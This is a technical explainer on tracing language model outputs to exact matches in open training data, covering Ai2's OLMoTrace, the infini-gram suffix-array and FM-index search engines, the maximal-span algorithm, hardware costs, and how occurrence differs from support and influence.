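# Tracing language model outputs to verbatim spans in open training data

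## What a trace to training text is and what it requires

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It learns to do this from a very large body of text, its training corpus. Tracing an answer means searching that corpus for exact matches to phrases in the answer, then linking any matching phrases to the documents that contain them. In April 2025, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, released OLMoTrace, a tool that does this for its own OLMo family of models. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) present it in *OLMOTRACE* as the first system to search a model's full, multi-trillion-token training data in real time. It took about four and a half seconds per answer on 98 test conversations.

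*Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM* (2025), by the software developer Willison, gives a fair idea of what a trace returns. Willison asked Ai2's model Olmo 3 32B Think for a conference biography of himself, and it wrongly described him as a co-founder of the company Cohere and an employee of Anthropic. He then ran OLMoTrace on the answer. It linked one phrase, "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", to a document about a different man, Matt Hall, who lives in New York. It linked another, "societal implications of technology, emphasizing the", to a passage on responsibility and innovation. Willison found the results disappointing because none of the documents had anything to do with him.

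The search had worked as designed, though. OLMoTrace looks for words, and the words were there.

### Tokens, stages and the size of the corpus

The search compares tokens without regard to meaning. OLMoTrace's index uses the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 2 model, in which "University of Washington" is three tokens, and a match is the same three in the same order. The vocabulary also affects a corpus's token count. *API Endpoint*, the documentation for OLMoTrace's search engine, infini-gram, lists the same sample of 13.1 million documents as 9.2 billion tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary and 8.0 billion in OLMo's, so token counts for different models are only roughly comparable.

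Developers train a model in stages, each with its own text. In pretraining the model practises predicting the next token over trillions of tokens of general text. Mid-training continues the exercise on a smaller, selected mix. Post-training then teaches the model to answer and behave as an assistant, using example answers to imitate, pairs of better and worse answers, and problems whose solutions a program can check. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, one of the three models that OLMoTrace first covered, Liu and colleagues give these sizes:

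| Stage | Documents | Tokens | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3,081 million | 4,575 billion | 99.2% |
| Mid-training | 81 million | 34 billion | 0.7% |
| Post-training | 1.7 million | 1.6 billion | 0.03% |
| Total | 3,164 million | 4,611 billion | |

The mid-training row excludes sources already in the pretraining data, so it counts only the text that mid-training added, not all the text used in that stage.

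The index should include the post-training data, even though pretraining text makes up most of the total. When OLMo correctly solved a counting problem from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, Liu and colleagues found one line of its working (the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, which is 210) verbatim in the post-training data. A search of the pretraining text alone would have missed that document, which is a plausible source for the calculation.

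Completeness matters even more when a search finds no match. Searching half a corpus can show that a phrase is in it, but finding no match there means very little, because the phrase may be in the other half.

The text must also be what the model was trained on. Developers collect more text than they use. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens and a pretraining mix of about 6 trillion drawn from it, both of which were released. A phrase that occurs only in the unused part of the pool played no part in pretraining, and since a mix can repeat some documents, counts from the pool can misstate how often a phrase appeared in training. Reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that uses checkable problems, adds a smaller complication. Its datasets supply prompts, but the model itself generates the rewarded answers during training,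 so a search for source documents will not account for them.

### Occurrence, support and influence

Someone who follows a highlighted phrase to a training document may want to know any of three things.

The simplest question is whether the words appear, token for token, in the training corpus. Searching a complete index answers it, and in Willison's case the words did appear.

A document supports a claim if it states or entails it. In an example from Liu and colleagues, OLMoTrace found OLMo's phrase "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair," in the training data. A reader can open one of the documents containing the phrase, often follow it to the original web page, and judge whether the page makes the same claim and deserves trust. A document can also contain a phrase without supporting the claim. In the case of Willison's biography, a sentence about where Matt Hall lives is no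 evidence about Simon Willison. A document can also support a claim without containing a long exact match. For example, a training document that reads "Seattle put up the Space Needle for its world's fair in 1962" would fully support OLMo's claim, but a search for long exact matches would miss it because it shares only a few consecutive words with OLMo's sentence.

Influence concerns what the document did to the model, and its definition is a counterfactual. Take the training run as it happened and repeat it with the same code, settings and order of examples, leaving out one document. Give both models the same prompt and compare how probable each makes the answer in question. For a corpus *D*, a document *z* in it, a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, one natural way to write the influence of *z* is

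$$I(z) = \log p(y \mid x;\, D) - \log p(y \mid x;\, D \setminus z)$$

where $p(y \mid x;\, D)$ is the probability that a model trained on *D* gives to *y* after reading *x*, and $D \setminus z$ is the corpus without *z*. A positive value means that the document made the answer more likely. At zero, the model would have given the answer just as readily without it.

A document can contain a piece of text without having much influence on a model's ability to produce it. "University of Washington" occurs 2,349,754 times in RedPajama, one of the public corpora in infini-gram's index, and every document that contains the name is a correct match for it. A model trained without any one of those documents would surely write the name just as fluently. The influence of a single match is therefore close to zero, even though the model plainly learned the name from the documents as a group.

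Training text probably often influences outputs that do not occur in it, though this is harder to see. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Riedl (2026) used gradients (the parameter changes that training examples would produce) to estimate which kinds of pretraining text Olmo 3 7B relies on when it answers questions about social situations, and found that literature was one of them. Making the model unlearn literary text that scored high on this estimate lowered its score on SocialIQA, a test of social reasoning, more than unlearning random text from the same topic did. A novel can evidently help a model judge how a slighted friend will react without containing any phrase from its answer. Riedl acknowledges that the check is only partial, and removing something from a finished model is not the same as never having trained on it.

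Nobody measures influence by the definition at full scale because it is too expensive. Ettinger and colleagues needed about 56 days on 1,024 H100 processors to train and evaluate Olmo 3 Think 32B, which comes to $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. A counterfactual run would cost about as much and would test only one document or group of documents. Outsiders can retrain a model when its developer publishes everything. In *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026) repeated the pretraining and mid-training of the smaller Olmo 3 model on Google's hardware and matched the original on held-out text. But two runs on identical data can differ slightly by chance, and the effect of one document among billions may well be smaller than that difference. Researchers therefore estimate influence with gradient-based methods.

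Liu and colleagues warn readers not to treat the documents OLMoTrace retrieves as causes of the output, or as evidence or citations for it. They offer only the heuristic that training text which shares wording with an answer is likely to have influenced it. Ai2 has been less careful in its publicity. In a passage that Willison quotes from the Olmo 3 launch, Ai2 promised that OLMoTrace users can see "not only what the model is doing, but why". The paper's account is the one to rely on. A trace shows that the text occurs in the training data, and it gives a person somewhere to start in working out whether that text influenced the output and whether it supports it.

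### Documents fetched before the answer, and after it

OLMoTrace's panel looks much like the list of sources beside an answer from Perplexity or Google's AI Overviews. Those services use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system fetches documents that seem relevant to the user's question and gives them to the model before it writes, so that they can influence its answer. OLMoTrace searches only after the model has finished writing, so the search doesn't affect the answer.

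Fetched documents and training documents differ most clearly in how easily one can test their influence on an answer. Deleting a fetched document from the prompt and running the model again takes seconds, while the same test on a training document requires a new training run. An answer can also involve both kinds of source. If a model with open training data answers from fetched pages, and a phrase in its answer appears in one of those pages, a matching training document is a poor explanation for the phrase, however exact the match.

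Like a trace, a web search can be run after the model has answered, but it searches the web instead of the training data. Google's Gemini app, for instance, has a "double-check response" feature that highlights parts of an answer and shows similar search results. This can be better than a trace for checking a claim, since the web is more up to date than any training corpus, but it is a bad way to find out where the wording came from. A page that went online last week may support a sentence from a model that finished training a year ago, but the model cannot have learned the sentence from that page. Search engines also drop results for speed or profit, as Liu and colleagues point out, and a page in the training data may since have disappeared from the web.

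### Which models can be traced in late 2026

A trace needs public training text and a searchable index of it. The index is the rarer of the two.

Tracing is still best supported for the three models that OLMoTrace covered at launch: OLMo 2 32B Instruct, OLMo 2 13B Instruct and the smaller OLMoE. The public infini-gram search service has a separate index for each, covering about 4.61 trillion tokens, so anyone can count occurrences of a phrase or retrieve documents, either with a program or through Ai2's website.

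Olmo 3 followed in November 2025 with a new corpus, Dolma 3. In its *Olmo 3* announcement, Ai2 promised full traceability to the training data, and the data is public. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it consists of 5.5 trillion tokens of pretraining text, 100 billion for mid-training and 100 billion for an added stage on long documents, followed by a post-training collection called Dolci. The European Open Source AI Index, a database of how open each release is, names the datasets for the December 2025 update, Olmo 3.1 32B Think. Willison's trace shows that OLMoTrace worked with Olmo 3 in the Ai2 Playground, Ai2's demonstration site, from the week of release. Ai2's *Tracing distinctive language in AI-written text* (July 2026) still describes OLMoTrace as linking the output of Olmo models to matching text in their training data.

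Tracing is harder outside the Playground. In June 2026, infini-gram's public list included no index of Dolma 3 or of any Olmo 3 model. Someone who wants to count phrases in Dolma 3, or to confirm that a search covers every stage, has to download the data and build an index. The core of OLMoTrace is open source, so the obstacles are storage and time more than permission.

Ai2 has since turned to other projects. In October, *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) described training software for a coming generation of Olmo, and on 30 November Ai2 released Olmicro, five small models for studying how abilities develop during training. The Olmicro announcement does not mention OLMoTrace.

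Several other groups publish their training data. Ai2 counts Marin, which began at Stanford, and the Swiss model Apertus as fully open. As of August 2026, Apertus also ranks near the top of the European Open Source AI Index. According to the newsletter Interconnects, the LLM360 project released all the data for K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model, including 12 trillion tokens of pretraining text and the fine-tuning examples. Infini-gram doesn't list an index for any of these three models.

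*Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the Marin team prepared training data from 152 open datasets with 25.25 trillion tokens. The team removed 2.33 billion duplicate documents and text that overlapped with benchmark tests, sorted the rest into 200 groups by topic and quality, and worked out how heavily to sample each group. The source list and processing code are public. An accurate trace would have to follow those steps through to the final sample, because a matching document in the raw collection may not have been used in training.

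| Models | Public training text | Ready-made search |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 Instruct (32B, 13B), OLMoE | All stages | OLMoTrace and infini-gram's public service |
| Olmo 3 | All stages | OLMoTrace in the Ai2 Playground |
| Apertus, K2-V2, Marin | Yes | None on infini-gram's list |
| Nemotron 3 | Most, not all | None on infini-gram's list |
| Qwen 3, Llama 3.1 | Pretraining text unpublished | Not possible for the full corpus |

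NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models are hard to classify in that table because, according to Interconnects, the vast majority of their data is open, but not all of it. A match in the open data would be as good as any other, but finding no match there would not rule one out in the undisclosed data.

The developers of some open models, such as Qwen 3, publish the weights (the billions of numbers that training produces) but not the pretraining text. Anyone can download the weights, run or modify the model, and compute the probability it assigns to a given sentence, but they can't use the weights to list or search the training documents. A high probability is also weak evidence that a sentence was in the training text, because a model assigns high probability to ordinary, well-formed sentences whether or not it was trained on them.

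*Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as fully open only if anyone can derive its weights again from public sources by public steps. A model with open weights but an unpublished corpus does not qualify. This standard is stricter than necessary for checking whether a span occurs in the training data, which requires only the text. A counterfactual run also requires the training recipe. Ai2's Tülu 3 is a partial case because it adds published post-training data to Meta's Llama 3.1, so one could trace its answers to the post-training examples but not to the data used to train Llama 3.1.

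When a model's training data is closed, outsiders can only search other corpora. In 2026, readers suspected that a machine had written a story that won a Commonwealth Foundation prize. Xinyue Liu, a student of the computer scientist Tuhin Chakrabarty at Stony Brook University, ran the story through infini-gram's public corpora and found that its phrase "sour tang of fermenting" echoed a line on a fan-fiction website. Chakrabarty, whom Ai2 interviewed about the work, calls such finds circumstantial evidence. That seems right, because the search shows only that the phrase existed in public text that a model may have been trained on. If a model wrote the story, nobody outside the company that trained it can say whether that text was in its training data.

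## Indexing the corpus and finding every longest match

Infini-gram, the search engine underneath OLMoTrace, sorts the corpus once in advance, because scanning all 4.6 trillion tokens for every phrase in an answer would take far too long. It can then find a phrase much as a person finds a word in a dictionary, by opening it in the middle, checking whether the word comes earlier or later, and repeating.

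### The suffix array

A suffix is the text from a given token to the end of the corpus, so the corpus has one suffix per token. A suffix array lists the starting positions of all the suffixes, sorted by the text that begins at each position.

Suppose the whole training corpus is "the cat sat on the mat . the dog sat on the rug ." That is 14 tokens, counting each full stop as one. Sorting its suffixes alphabetically, with full stops before letters, gives this list:

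| Row | Starts at token | Text from there on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | . |
| 2 | 7 | . the dog sat on the rug . |
| 3 | 2 | cat sat on the mat . the dog … |
| 4 | 9 | dog sat on the rug . |
| 5 | 6 | mat . the dog sat on … |
| 6 | 4 | on the mat . the dog … |
| 7 | 11 | on the rug . |
| 8 | 13 | rug . |
| 9 | 3 | sat on the mat . the dog … |
| 10 | 10 | sat on the rug . |
| 11 | 1 | the cat sat on the mat . … |
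| 12 | 8 | the dog sat on the rug . |
| 13 | 5 | the mat . the dog sat … |
| 14 | 12 | the rug . |

The suffix array is only the middle column. A program can use the position to read the text on the right from the corpus.

Suffixes that begin with the same phrase are always in neighbouring rows. To find "sat on", a program can start at row 8, "rug .", which comes before it alphabetically, so rows 1 to 8 are ruled out. Row 12, "the dog sat on the rug .", comes after it, which rules out rows 12 to 14. Row 10 begins with "sat on", and so does row 9, which is the first match because row 8 is already ruled out. Row 11 begins with "the cat", so row 10 is the last match. The phrase therefore occurs twice, at tokens 3 and 10.

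The search read five of the 14 rows, which is a small reduction, but binary search helps more as the corpus grows. Each step halves the rows left to consider, so doubling the corpus adds only one step. With 500 billion tokens, about 39 steps are enough to find where a phrase begins in the list. A common phrase also takes no longer to count than a rare one, since the program needs only the first and last matching rows.

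A real search returns the same kind of result. *Python Package*, the manual for running infini-gram on one's own machine, gives an example of a search for "natural language processing" in a sample corpus of 394 million tokens. The matches fill rows 365,362,993 to 365,363,068 of the suffix array, so the phrase occurs 76 times.

### Infini-gram at full scale

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) built suffix arrays for four public corpora totaling about 5 trillion tokens, in order to predict the next token of a text by looking up what had followed the same words elsewhere. The usual tool for this was a table of counts for every phrase up to some fixed length. For RedPajama, a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, a table of five-token phrases would take 28 terabytes. The suffix array and the text together take about 10 terabytes and work for phrases of any length.

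Infini-gram first converts the corpus to tokens and writes each token as a two-byte number. It then adds a pointer for each token, which is that token's entry in the suffix array. A corpus of *N* tokens makes a file of 2*N* bytes, and a pointer has to be long enough to pick out any place in that file. The index therefore needs

$$2 + \left\lceil \frac{\log_2(2N)}{8} \right\rceil \text{ bytes per token}$$

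which comes to 7 for anything between about 2 billion and 550 billion tokens. The sort follows the bytes of the token numbers instead of the alphabet. This makes no difference to the search, because any fixed order puts identical phrases side by side.

The two-byte format limits the vocabulary to about 65,000 tokens, which is enough for Llama 2's 32,000. If a model has a larger vocabulary, its corpus can be indexed only with another model's tokens.

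Larger corpora must be split into pieces called shards. infini-gram's guide to building an index, *Indexing Custom Datasets*, limits each shard to 2<sup>39</sup> tokens, or roughly 500 billion, the most a five-byte pointer can address. Shards may need to be smaller because sorting constantly jumps around the text, so all of a shard's tokens must fit in memory. The guide recommends filling no more than 80% of it. A machine with 512 gigabytes of memory can hold about 220 billion tokens, so the Pile, an older public corpus of 383 billion tokens, needs two shards. Its finished index takes 2.7 terabytes, and the build needs another 2.3 terabytes for temporary files. Liu and colleagues took about 48 hours to sort RedPajama on one machine with 128 processors and a terabyte of memory.

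The same rules give a rough estimate for the missing Olmo 3 index. An index of the model's 5.7 trillion tokens of text from before post-training would take up at least 40 terabytes, in a dozen or so shards. Building full-size shards would require a machine with about 1.25 terabytes of memory, but a machine with less memory could build the index in more, smaller shards.

The corpus can be split into shards without changing the results, because a phrase's count in the whole corpus is the sum of its counts in the shards. Separate indexes can be combined in the same way. According to infini-gram, the three OLMo models share the indexes for their pretraining text, which take up nearly 35 tebibytes (a tebibyte is about 1.1 terabytes). Each model also has its own index, of less than 270 gibibytes, for mid-training and post-training. A fourth model that started from the same pretraining text would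 need only another small index. These files are somewhat larger than they would be at 7 bytes per token, probably because they also hold details of each document, such as its web address.

Anyone can download the indexes, but Amazon charges about nine cents a gigabyte to transfer the large ones. At that rate, a full set for one OLMo model would cost more than $3,000, so the free public service makes more sense for occasional searches.

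Infini-gram keeps another sorted list, which records where each document begins. A binary search on that list finds the start and end of the document containing a match. Without the list, a program would have to read outwards from the match until it reached the document's boundaries, and Liu and colleagues found documents as long as 20 million tokens.

Everything stays on disk during a search, so a small machine without graphics processors is enough. On an eight-core machine, counting a phrase in RedPajama took 9 to 20 milliseconds on average, and a 1,000-token phrase took no longer than a two-token phrase. Disk reads take up nearly all of that time. Computers usually fetch data in blocks of about 4,000 bytes, enough for 2,000 tokens, so comparing a long phrase rarely takes more reads than comparing a short one.

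### Which matches count

OLMoTrace doesn't ask the user to pick a phrase. It has to find the matching phrases in the response by itself, and Liu and colleagues set three conditions for them in the OLMoTrace paper:

1. The span occurs at least once, token for token, in the training corpus.
2. It contains no full stop or line break, except as its last token, and it does not begin or end partway through a word.
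3. It is not part of a longer span that meets the first two conditions.

The rule about whole words prevents misleading matches. Suppose a vocabulary splits "catalogue" into "cat" and "alogue". Without the rule, "the catalogue" in a response would match unrelated uses of "the cat" in the training data.

Because of the rule about full stops, the length of a span doesn't show how much text a response has in common with a document. Suppose a model trained on the toy corpus writes "the cat sat on the mat . the dog". All nine tokens occur in the corpus in that order, but OLMoTrace would report two spans, "the cat sat on the mat ." and "the dog". A whole paragraph copied from a training document would appear as a series of matches, none longer than a sentence. A reader can find the full overlap by comparing the response with the document, or check a longer passage by sending it to infini-gram directly,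 since infini-gram's search has no such rule. Full stops in decimals and abbreviations probably split spans too, because the rule applies to the token and not to the end of a sentence.

The third condition removes a lot of repetition. If "the cat sat on the" occurs in the corpus, so does every shorter span within it, such as "cat sat on", and listing them all would add no information.

### One lookup per starting position

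The obvious way to find these spans is to try every one. A response of *L* tokens has

$$\frac{L(L+1)}{2}$$

spans, since a span can start at any token and end at that token or any later one. In Liu and colleagues' test the average response had 458 tokens, which gives 105,111 spans. Checking each of them by reading through trillions of tokens is out of the question. Even with infini-gram, at 20 milliseconds a count, checking them one after another would take about 35 minutes.

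OLMoTrace needs far fewer lookups because at most one maximal span can begin at each token. If two matches begin at the same token, the shorter one is part of the longer one, so the third condition rules it out. OLMoTrace therefore only needs to find the longest match from each starting position.

One could find the longest match at each position by looking up the first token, then the first two, then the first three, until the count drops to zero. A binary search over lengths would be quicker, taking around nine or ten lookups per position. OLMoTrace, by Liu and colleagues, needs only one lookup per position, for all the text from there to the end of the response. This lookup nearly always fails, since few responses end with a long copied passage, but the place where it fails can be used to find the longest match.

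A failed binary search ends between two neighbouring rows, where the text would have been if the corpus had contained it. At least one of those rows begins with the longest match, *p*. This is because all the suffixes beginning with *p* occupy consecutive rows, and the text being looked up also begins with *p*, so it sorts inside that block or at one edge of it. OLMoTrace therefore compares the text with both neighbours, token by token, and keeps the longer match.

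Suppose the model answers "the cat sat on the rug". The toy corpus doesn't contain this sentence. It has six tokens and 21 possible spans, but six lookups are enough:

| Starting token | Text looked up | Place in the suffix array | Longest match | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the cat sat on the rug | Between rows 11 and 12 | the cat sat on the | 5 |
| 2 | cat sat on the rug | Between rows 3 and 4 | cat sat on the | 5 |
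| 3 | sat on the rug | Row 10 | sat on the rug | 6 |
| 4 | on the rug | Row 7 | on the rug | 6 |
| 5 | the rug | Row 14 | the rug | 6 |
| 6 | rug | Row 8 | rug | 6 |

The first lookup fails. The sentence would fall between row 11, "the cat sat on the mat …", and row 12, "the dog sat on …". It shares five tokens with row 11 and one with row 12, so the longest match is "the cat sat on the". The second lookup also fails, and its longest match is "cat sat on the", from the neighbouring row 3. The lookups from the third token on succeed because the corpus contains all of the remaining text.

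Six candidates are left, and some are parts of others. OLMoTrace goes through them from left to right and keeps a candidate only if it ends later than every one before it:

- "the cat sat on the" ends at token 5. Nothing comes before it, so it stays.
- "cat sat on the" also ends at token 5, so it is part of the first match and drops out.
- "sat on the rug" ends at token 6, which is further than before, so it stays.
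- "on the rug", "the rug" and "rug" all end at token 6 as well, so they drop out.

That leaves two maximal spans, "the cat sat on the" and "sat on the rug". They overlap in "sat on the" and together cover the whole answer, even though nothing in the corpus describes the cat sitting on the rug.

A single pass works because the longest match from each token ends no earlier than the longest match from the token before it. If the text from token 2 to token 5 occurs in the corpus, so does the text from token 3 to token 5, and the longest match from token 3 must reach at least token 5. A candidate that starts after another and ends no later lies inside it.

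*Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data* (Liu, 2025), the doctoral thesis of OLMoTrace's lead developer, also gives the procedure in pseudocode, including the step that enforces the second condition. The program skips any starting token that falls in the middle of a word. After finding the longest match from a position, it removes tokens from the end until the match ends with a complete word and contains no full stop or line break before its last token. The shortened match needs no new lookup, because the beginning of a phrase that occurs in the corpus must occur there too. Liu estimates that the overall number of queries falls from roughly 100,000 to about 500.

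When the corpus is split into shards, OLMoTrace runs each lookup in every shard and takes the longest match. The lookups are independent, so it can run them for all starting positions in parallel. It then filters the matches, keeping about one span for every 20 tokens of the response, and fetches documents only for those spans.

### Disk reads and hardware

A single infini-gram lookup spends most of its time waiting for the disk, because it has to read one row to determine which row to read next. Running hundreds of lookups at once keeps the disk busy, until speed is limited by the number of reads the disk can do per second.

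Liu and colleagues use this to estimate how long a trace should take. A binary search through one shard takes about 40 steps. Each step needs two disk reads, one to get a position from the suffix array and one to see the tokens at that position in the corpus. OLMo's index has 12 shards, so each token in the response requires

$$40 \times 2 \times 12 = 960 \text{ reads}$$

The disks can do up to 80,000 reads a second. A response of 100 tokens needs 96,000 reads and should take 1.2 seconds.

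The estimate counts only one search per shard, although OLMoTrace has to find the first and last matching rows and then run a second lookup to locate the documents. Its code combines the searches for both rows. The second lookup runs right after the first, when most of the data it needs is still in memory.

For 458 tokens, the same calculation gives 5.5 seconds. The measured average was 4.46 seconds, which includes fetching extracts from the documents but not the final step of ranking the documents. Liu and colleagues consider the two figures consistent. The real system is probably faster because it skips starting positions in the middle of words, and because every search begins with the same few rows, which are soon in memory.

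Most of the reads in a lookup come from splitting the corpus into 12 shards. Halving a shard saves only one step out of 40, while each additional shard adds a complete search. With the whole corpus in one shard, a lookup would take about 42 steps and 84 reads instead of 960, but building that shard would require holding more than 9 terabytes of tokens in memory. For tracing, it is therefore best to make the shards as large as the available memory allows.

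Settings that speed up a single search can slow down a trace. Infini-gram normally prefetches the parts of the index it is likely to need next, which makes a single query about five times faster. Some of these reads turn out to be unnecessary. They don't matter when the disk is mostly idle, but a trace already uses the disk at full capacity, so Liu and colleagues turned prefetching off.

The hardware is otherwise modest for a corpus of this size. OLMoTrace runs on a rented Google Cloud machine with 64 virtual processors, 256 gigabytes of memory and no graphics processors. The indexes for the three OLMo models nearly fill its 40 terabytes of solid-state disk. Most of this data never enters memory, but the operating system keeps tables there to track where everything is on disk. The tables are about 0.2% of the size of the files, or about 80 gigabytes here. They grow as queries reach new parts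 of the index, and Liu recalls that they crashed the server before the team allowed for this growth. A second, identical machine uses the same disks, so the service can handle more traffic and keep running if one machine fails.

### The compressed alternative

A suffix array becomes expensive for collections much larger than one model's training data. Common Crawl, the web archive that supplies most pretraining text, holds about a petabyte (1,000 terabytes) of text. With earlier methods, storing a searchable index of that size would cost around $500,000 a month, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2026). *INFINI-GRAM MINI* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a search engine for such collections. It uses an FM-index, a compressed relative of the suffix array that biologists have long used to search DNA sequences.

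An FM-index stores the token that comes *before* each suffix, so it doesn't need most of the suffix array or even the original text. For the 14 rows of the toy corpus, these tokens are rug, mat, the, the, the, sat, sat, the, cat, dog, nothing (row 11 is the start of the corpus), full stop, on, on. Identical tokens tend to collect in runs, as "the", "sat" and "on" do here, so the list compresses well.

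The list is also enough for a search, which works through the phrase from its last token to its first. To find "sat on", start with the rows that begin with "on", which are rows 6 and 7. The token before each of them is "sat", so both are occurrences of "sat on". What remains is to find the rows where those occurrences begin. If the current rows run from *l* to *r*, then after adding a token *c* to the front of the phrase, the new rows are

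$$l' = C(c) + \text{Occ}(c,\, l-1) + 1, \qquad r' = C(c) + \text{Occ}(c,\, r)$$

where *C*(*c*) is the number of tokens in the corpus that sort before *c*, and Occ(*c*, *k*) is how often *c* appears among the first *k* entries of the list of preceding tokens. Eight tokens sort before "sat". The word appears no times in the first five entries of the list and twice in the first seven. The new rows are therefore 8 + 0 + 1 = 9 to 8 + 2 = 10, the same two rows that the binary search found. (A real FM-index also has an end marker, which this example leaves out. It keeps the counts aligned for every token.)

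To find where a match is in the corpus, infini-gram mini stores one in every 32 entries of the suffix array. If the entry for a match is missing, it steps backwards through the text one character at a time until it reaches a stored entry. It rebuilds documents in a similar way, character by character, because it has no plain copy of the text.

The resulting index is 0.44 times the size of the text. For the Pile, which is 1.3 terabytes of text, infini-gram mini's index takes 0.59 terabytes and infini-gram's takes about 2.7, so infini-gram mini's is between four and five times smaller. Xu and colleagues put it at 7% of the size of an ordinary suffix array, which exaggerates the difference between the two engines. Their ordinary suffix array is about six times the size of the text because it stores a five-byte pointer for every byte, whereas infini-gram stores a pointer for every token, and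 a token covers several bytes.

An FM-index is slower to search than a suffix array because it has to process the phrase one character at a time, with several disk reads for each. A suffix array takes about the same time for a phrase of any length. In a comparison on the Pile that Liu reports, infini-gram took 13 or 14 milliseconds whatever the length of the phrase, while infini-gram mini took 106 milliseconds for 10 characters and 696 for 100. Retrieving documents is also slower with an FM-index because the text is in pieces. On the public services, most queries take tens of milliseconds with infini-gram and seconds with infini-gram mini.

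| | Infini-gram | Infini-gram mini |
|---|---|---|
| Searches over | Tokens | Characters, stored as bytes |
| Index of the Pile (1.3 TB of text) | 2.7 TB | 0.59 TB |
| Counting a 100-character phrase in the Pile | 13 ms | 696 ms |
| Retrieving 3,000 characters from the Pile | Milliseconds | 1.9 s |
| Build time on one 128-processor machine | 1.4 trillion tokens in 2 days | 1.3 TB of text in 1.3 days |
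| Finding two phrases near each other | Yes | Impractical |

Infini-gram mini also takes longer to build, though the time is no longer prohibitive. The best existing FM-index software took 5,847 seconds to index an 8.7-gigabyte file, and Xu and colleagues cut this to 324 seconds. By October 2025 they had indexed 83 terabytes of text, including seven 2025 snapshots of Common Crawl, in the equivalent of 99 days on one machine. Infini-gram indexes two to three times as much text in a day, based on a rough conversion from tokens to bytes. Both engines need similar amounts of memory because they have to sort the suffixes first.

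Searching over characters avoids some problems caused by tokenization. Many vocabularies have one token for a word that follows a space and a different one for the same word after an opening quotation mark, so a token search can miss a match that a character search would find. A character search can also look for part of a word, a web address or a line of code regardless of how a tokenizer would split it. However, it will find "cat" inside "catalogue" unless the user adds a space.

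Infini-gram is better than infini-gram mini for searches that combine phrases. It can find documents in which two phrases occur within, say, 100 tokens of each other, which helps when the wording of a claim may vary but the names in it won't. In its sample corpus, "natural language processing" and "deep learning" occur within 100 tokens of each other 6 times, and within 1,000 tokens 14 times. If one of the phrases is very common, infini-gram checks only a sample of its occurrences and marks the count as approximate. Infini-gram mini would have to compute the position of every match for both phrases, which takes too long to be practical.

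For tracing whole responses, the suffix array is the better choice if there is enough disk space. On DCLM-baseline, a 16.7-terabyte web collection, infini-gram mini took an average of 1.7 seconds to count a 50-character string. At that speed, one lookup for each of 458 tokens would take 13 minutes in sequence. Running the lookups in parallel would help, but they would all have to share the same disk.

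The compressed index is more useful for jobs that cover a lot of text and can run overnight. Xu and colleagues used it to check whether questions from 24 standard language model tests had leaked onto the web. They cut each test item into overlapping 50-character pieces and counted how many of the pieces occurred in a collection. For 40.1% of the sampled passages from SQuAD, a reading test, at least 80% of the pieces occurred in DCLM-baseline. A check like this needs a very large number of counts but retrieves hardly any documents.

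## Choosing which matches and documents to show

OLMoTrace can find up to one maximal span for every word of a response. Highlighting them all would colour nearly the whole response and make the more distinctive matches hard to pick out. OLMoTrace therefore keeps a few spans, fetches a limited number of documents for each, merges spans that overlap, and sorts the documents by how well they fit the conversation. Each step leaves out some information, and the interface gives users little indication of what is missing.

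### Keeping the rarest wording

For a response of *L* tokens, Liu and colleagues keep 5% of *L* spans, rounded up. That makes 23 for the average response of 458 tokens in their test. They choose the spans with the lowest span unigram probability, the product of the corpus frequencies of a span's tokens:

$$P(s) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{c(t_i)}{N}$$

Here $t_1, \dots, t_n$ are the tokens in the span, $c(t)$ is the number of times token $t$ occurs in the training corpus, and *N* is the total number of tokens in the corpus. The system computes the frequency of every vocabulary token once and stores the results, so scoring a span takes only a few multiplications.

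Compare a common phrase, "at the end of the day", with a rarer one, "Swedish chess champion", and suppose that each word is one token. The frequencies here are invented round numbers: 1 in 25 for "the", 1 in 50 for "of", 1 in 250 for "at", 1 in 2,500 for "day" and 1 in 5,000 for "end". The common phrase then scores

$$\tfrac{1}{250} \times \tfrac{1}{25} \times \tfrac{1}{5{,}000} \times \tfrac{1}{50} \times \tfrac{1}{25} \times \tfrac{1}{2{,}500} \approx 1 \times 10^{-14}$$

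If "Swedish", "chess" and "champion" each have a frequency of 1 in 100,000, the rarer phrase scores

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^3 = 1 \times 10^{-15}$$

This product is ten times lower, so OLMoTrace would keep "Swedish chess champion" first, even though it is half as long. Longer spans still have an advantage, because each extra token makes the product smaller, but an extra "the" divides it by only 25, while an extra "chess" divides it by 100,000.

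*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists spans from a trace of a model's short biography of the singer Celine Dion, including "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began" and "performing at a young age and gained". The second has more words, but they would fit almost any musician's biography. The names in the first give it a much lower probability, so the filter would be less likely to remove it.

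The measure is worse at recognising stock phrases because it multiplies token frequencies as if tokens fell next to each other by chance. A familiar combination of uncommon words therefore looks rare. "University of Washington" is far more common in RedPajama than the frequencies of its separate tokens would suggest. This probably explains why "societal implications of technology, emphasizing the" passed the filter in Willison's trace. Few of its words are very common, but together they make a standard phrase in conference biographies. Frequencies for pairs of tokens would correct some of this, but Liu and colleagues decided against them because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about a billion possible pairs, which would take too long to compute.

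The quota also depends only on the length of the response. If an answer contains only clichés, OLMoTrace still highlights the least ordinary ones, and the quota is the same as for an equally long answer copied sentence by sentence from a dozen web pages. The number of highlights is therefore a poor guide to how much a response has in common with the corpus.

Text without a highlight may also have a match. In the 98 test conversations, Liu found that the spans left after filtering had a mean length of 10.4 tokens. With no overlap, 23 spans of that length would cover only 239 of the average response's 458 tokens. Roughly half of such a response would have no highlight even if every word belonged to a match.

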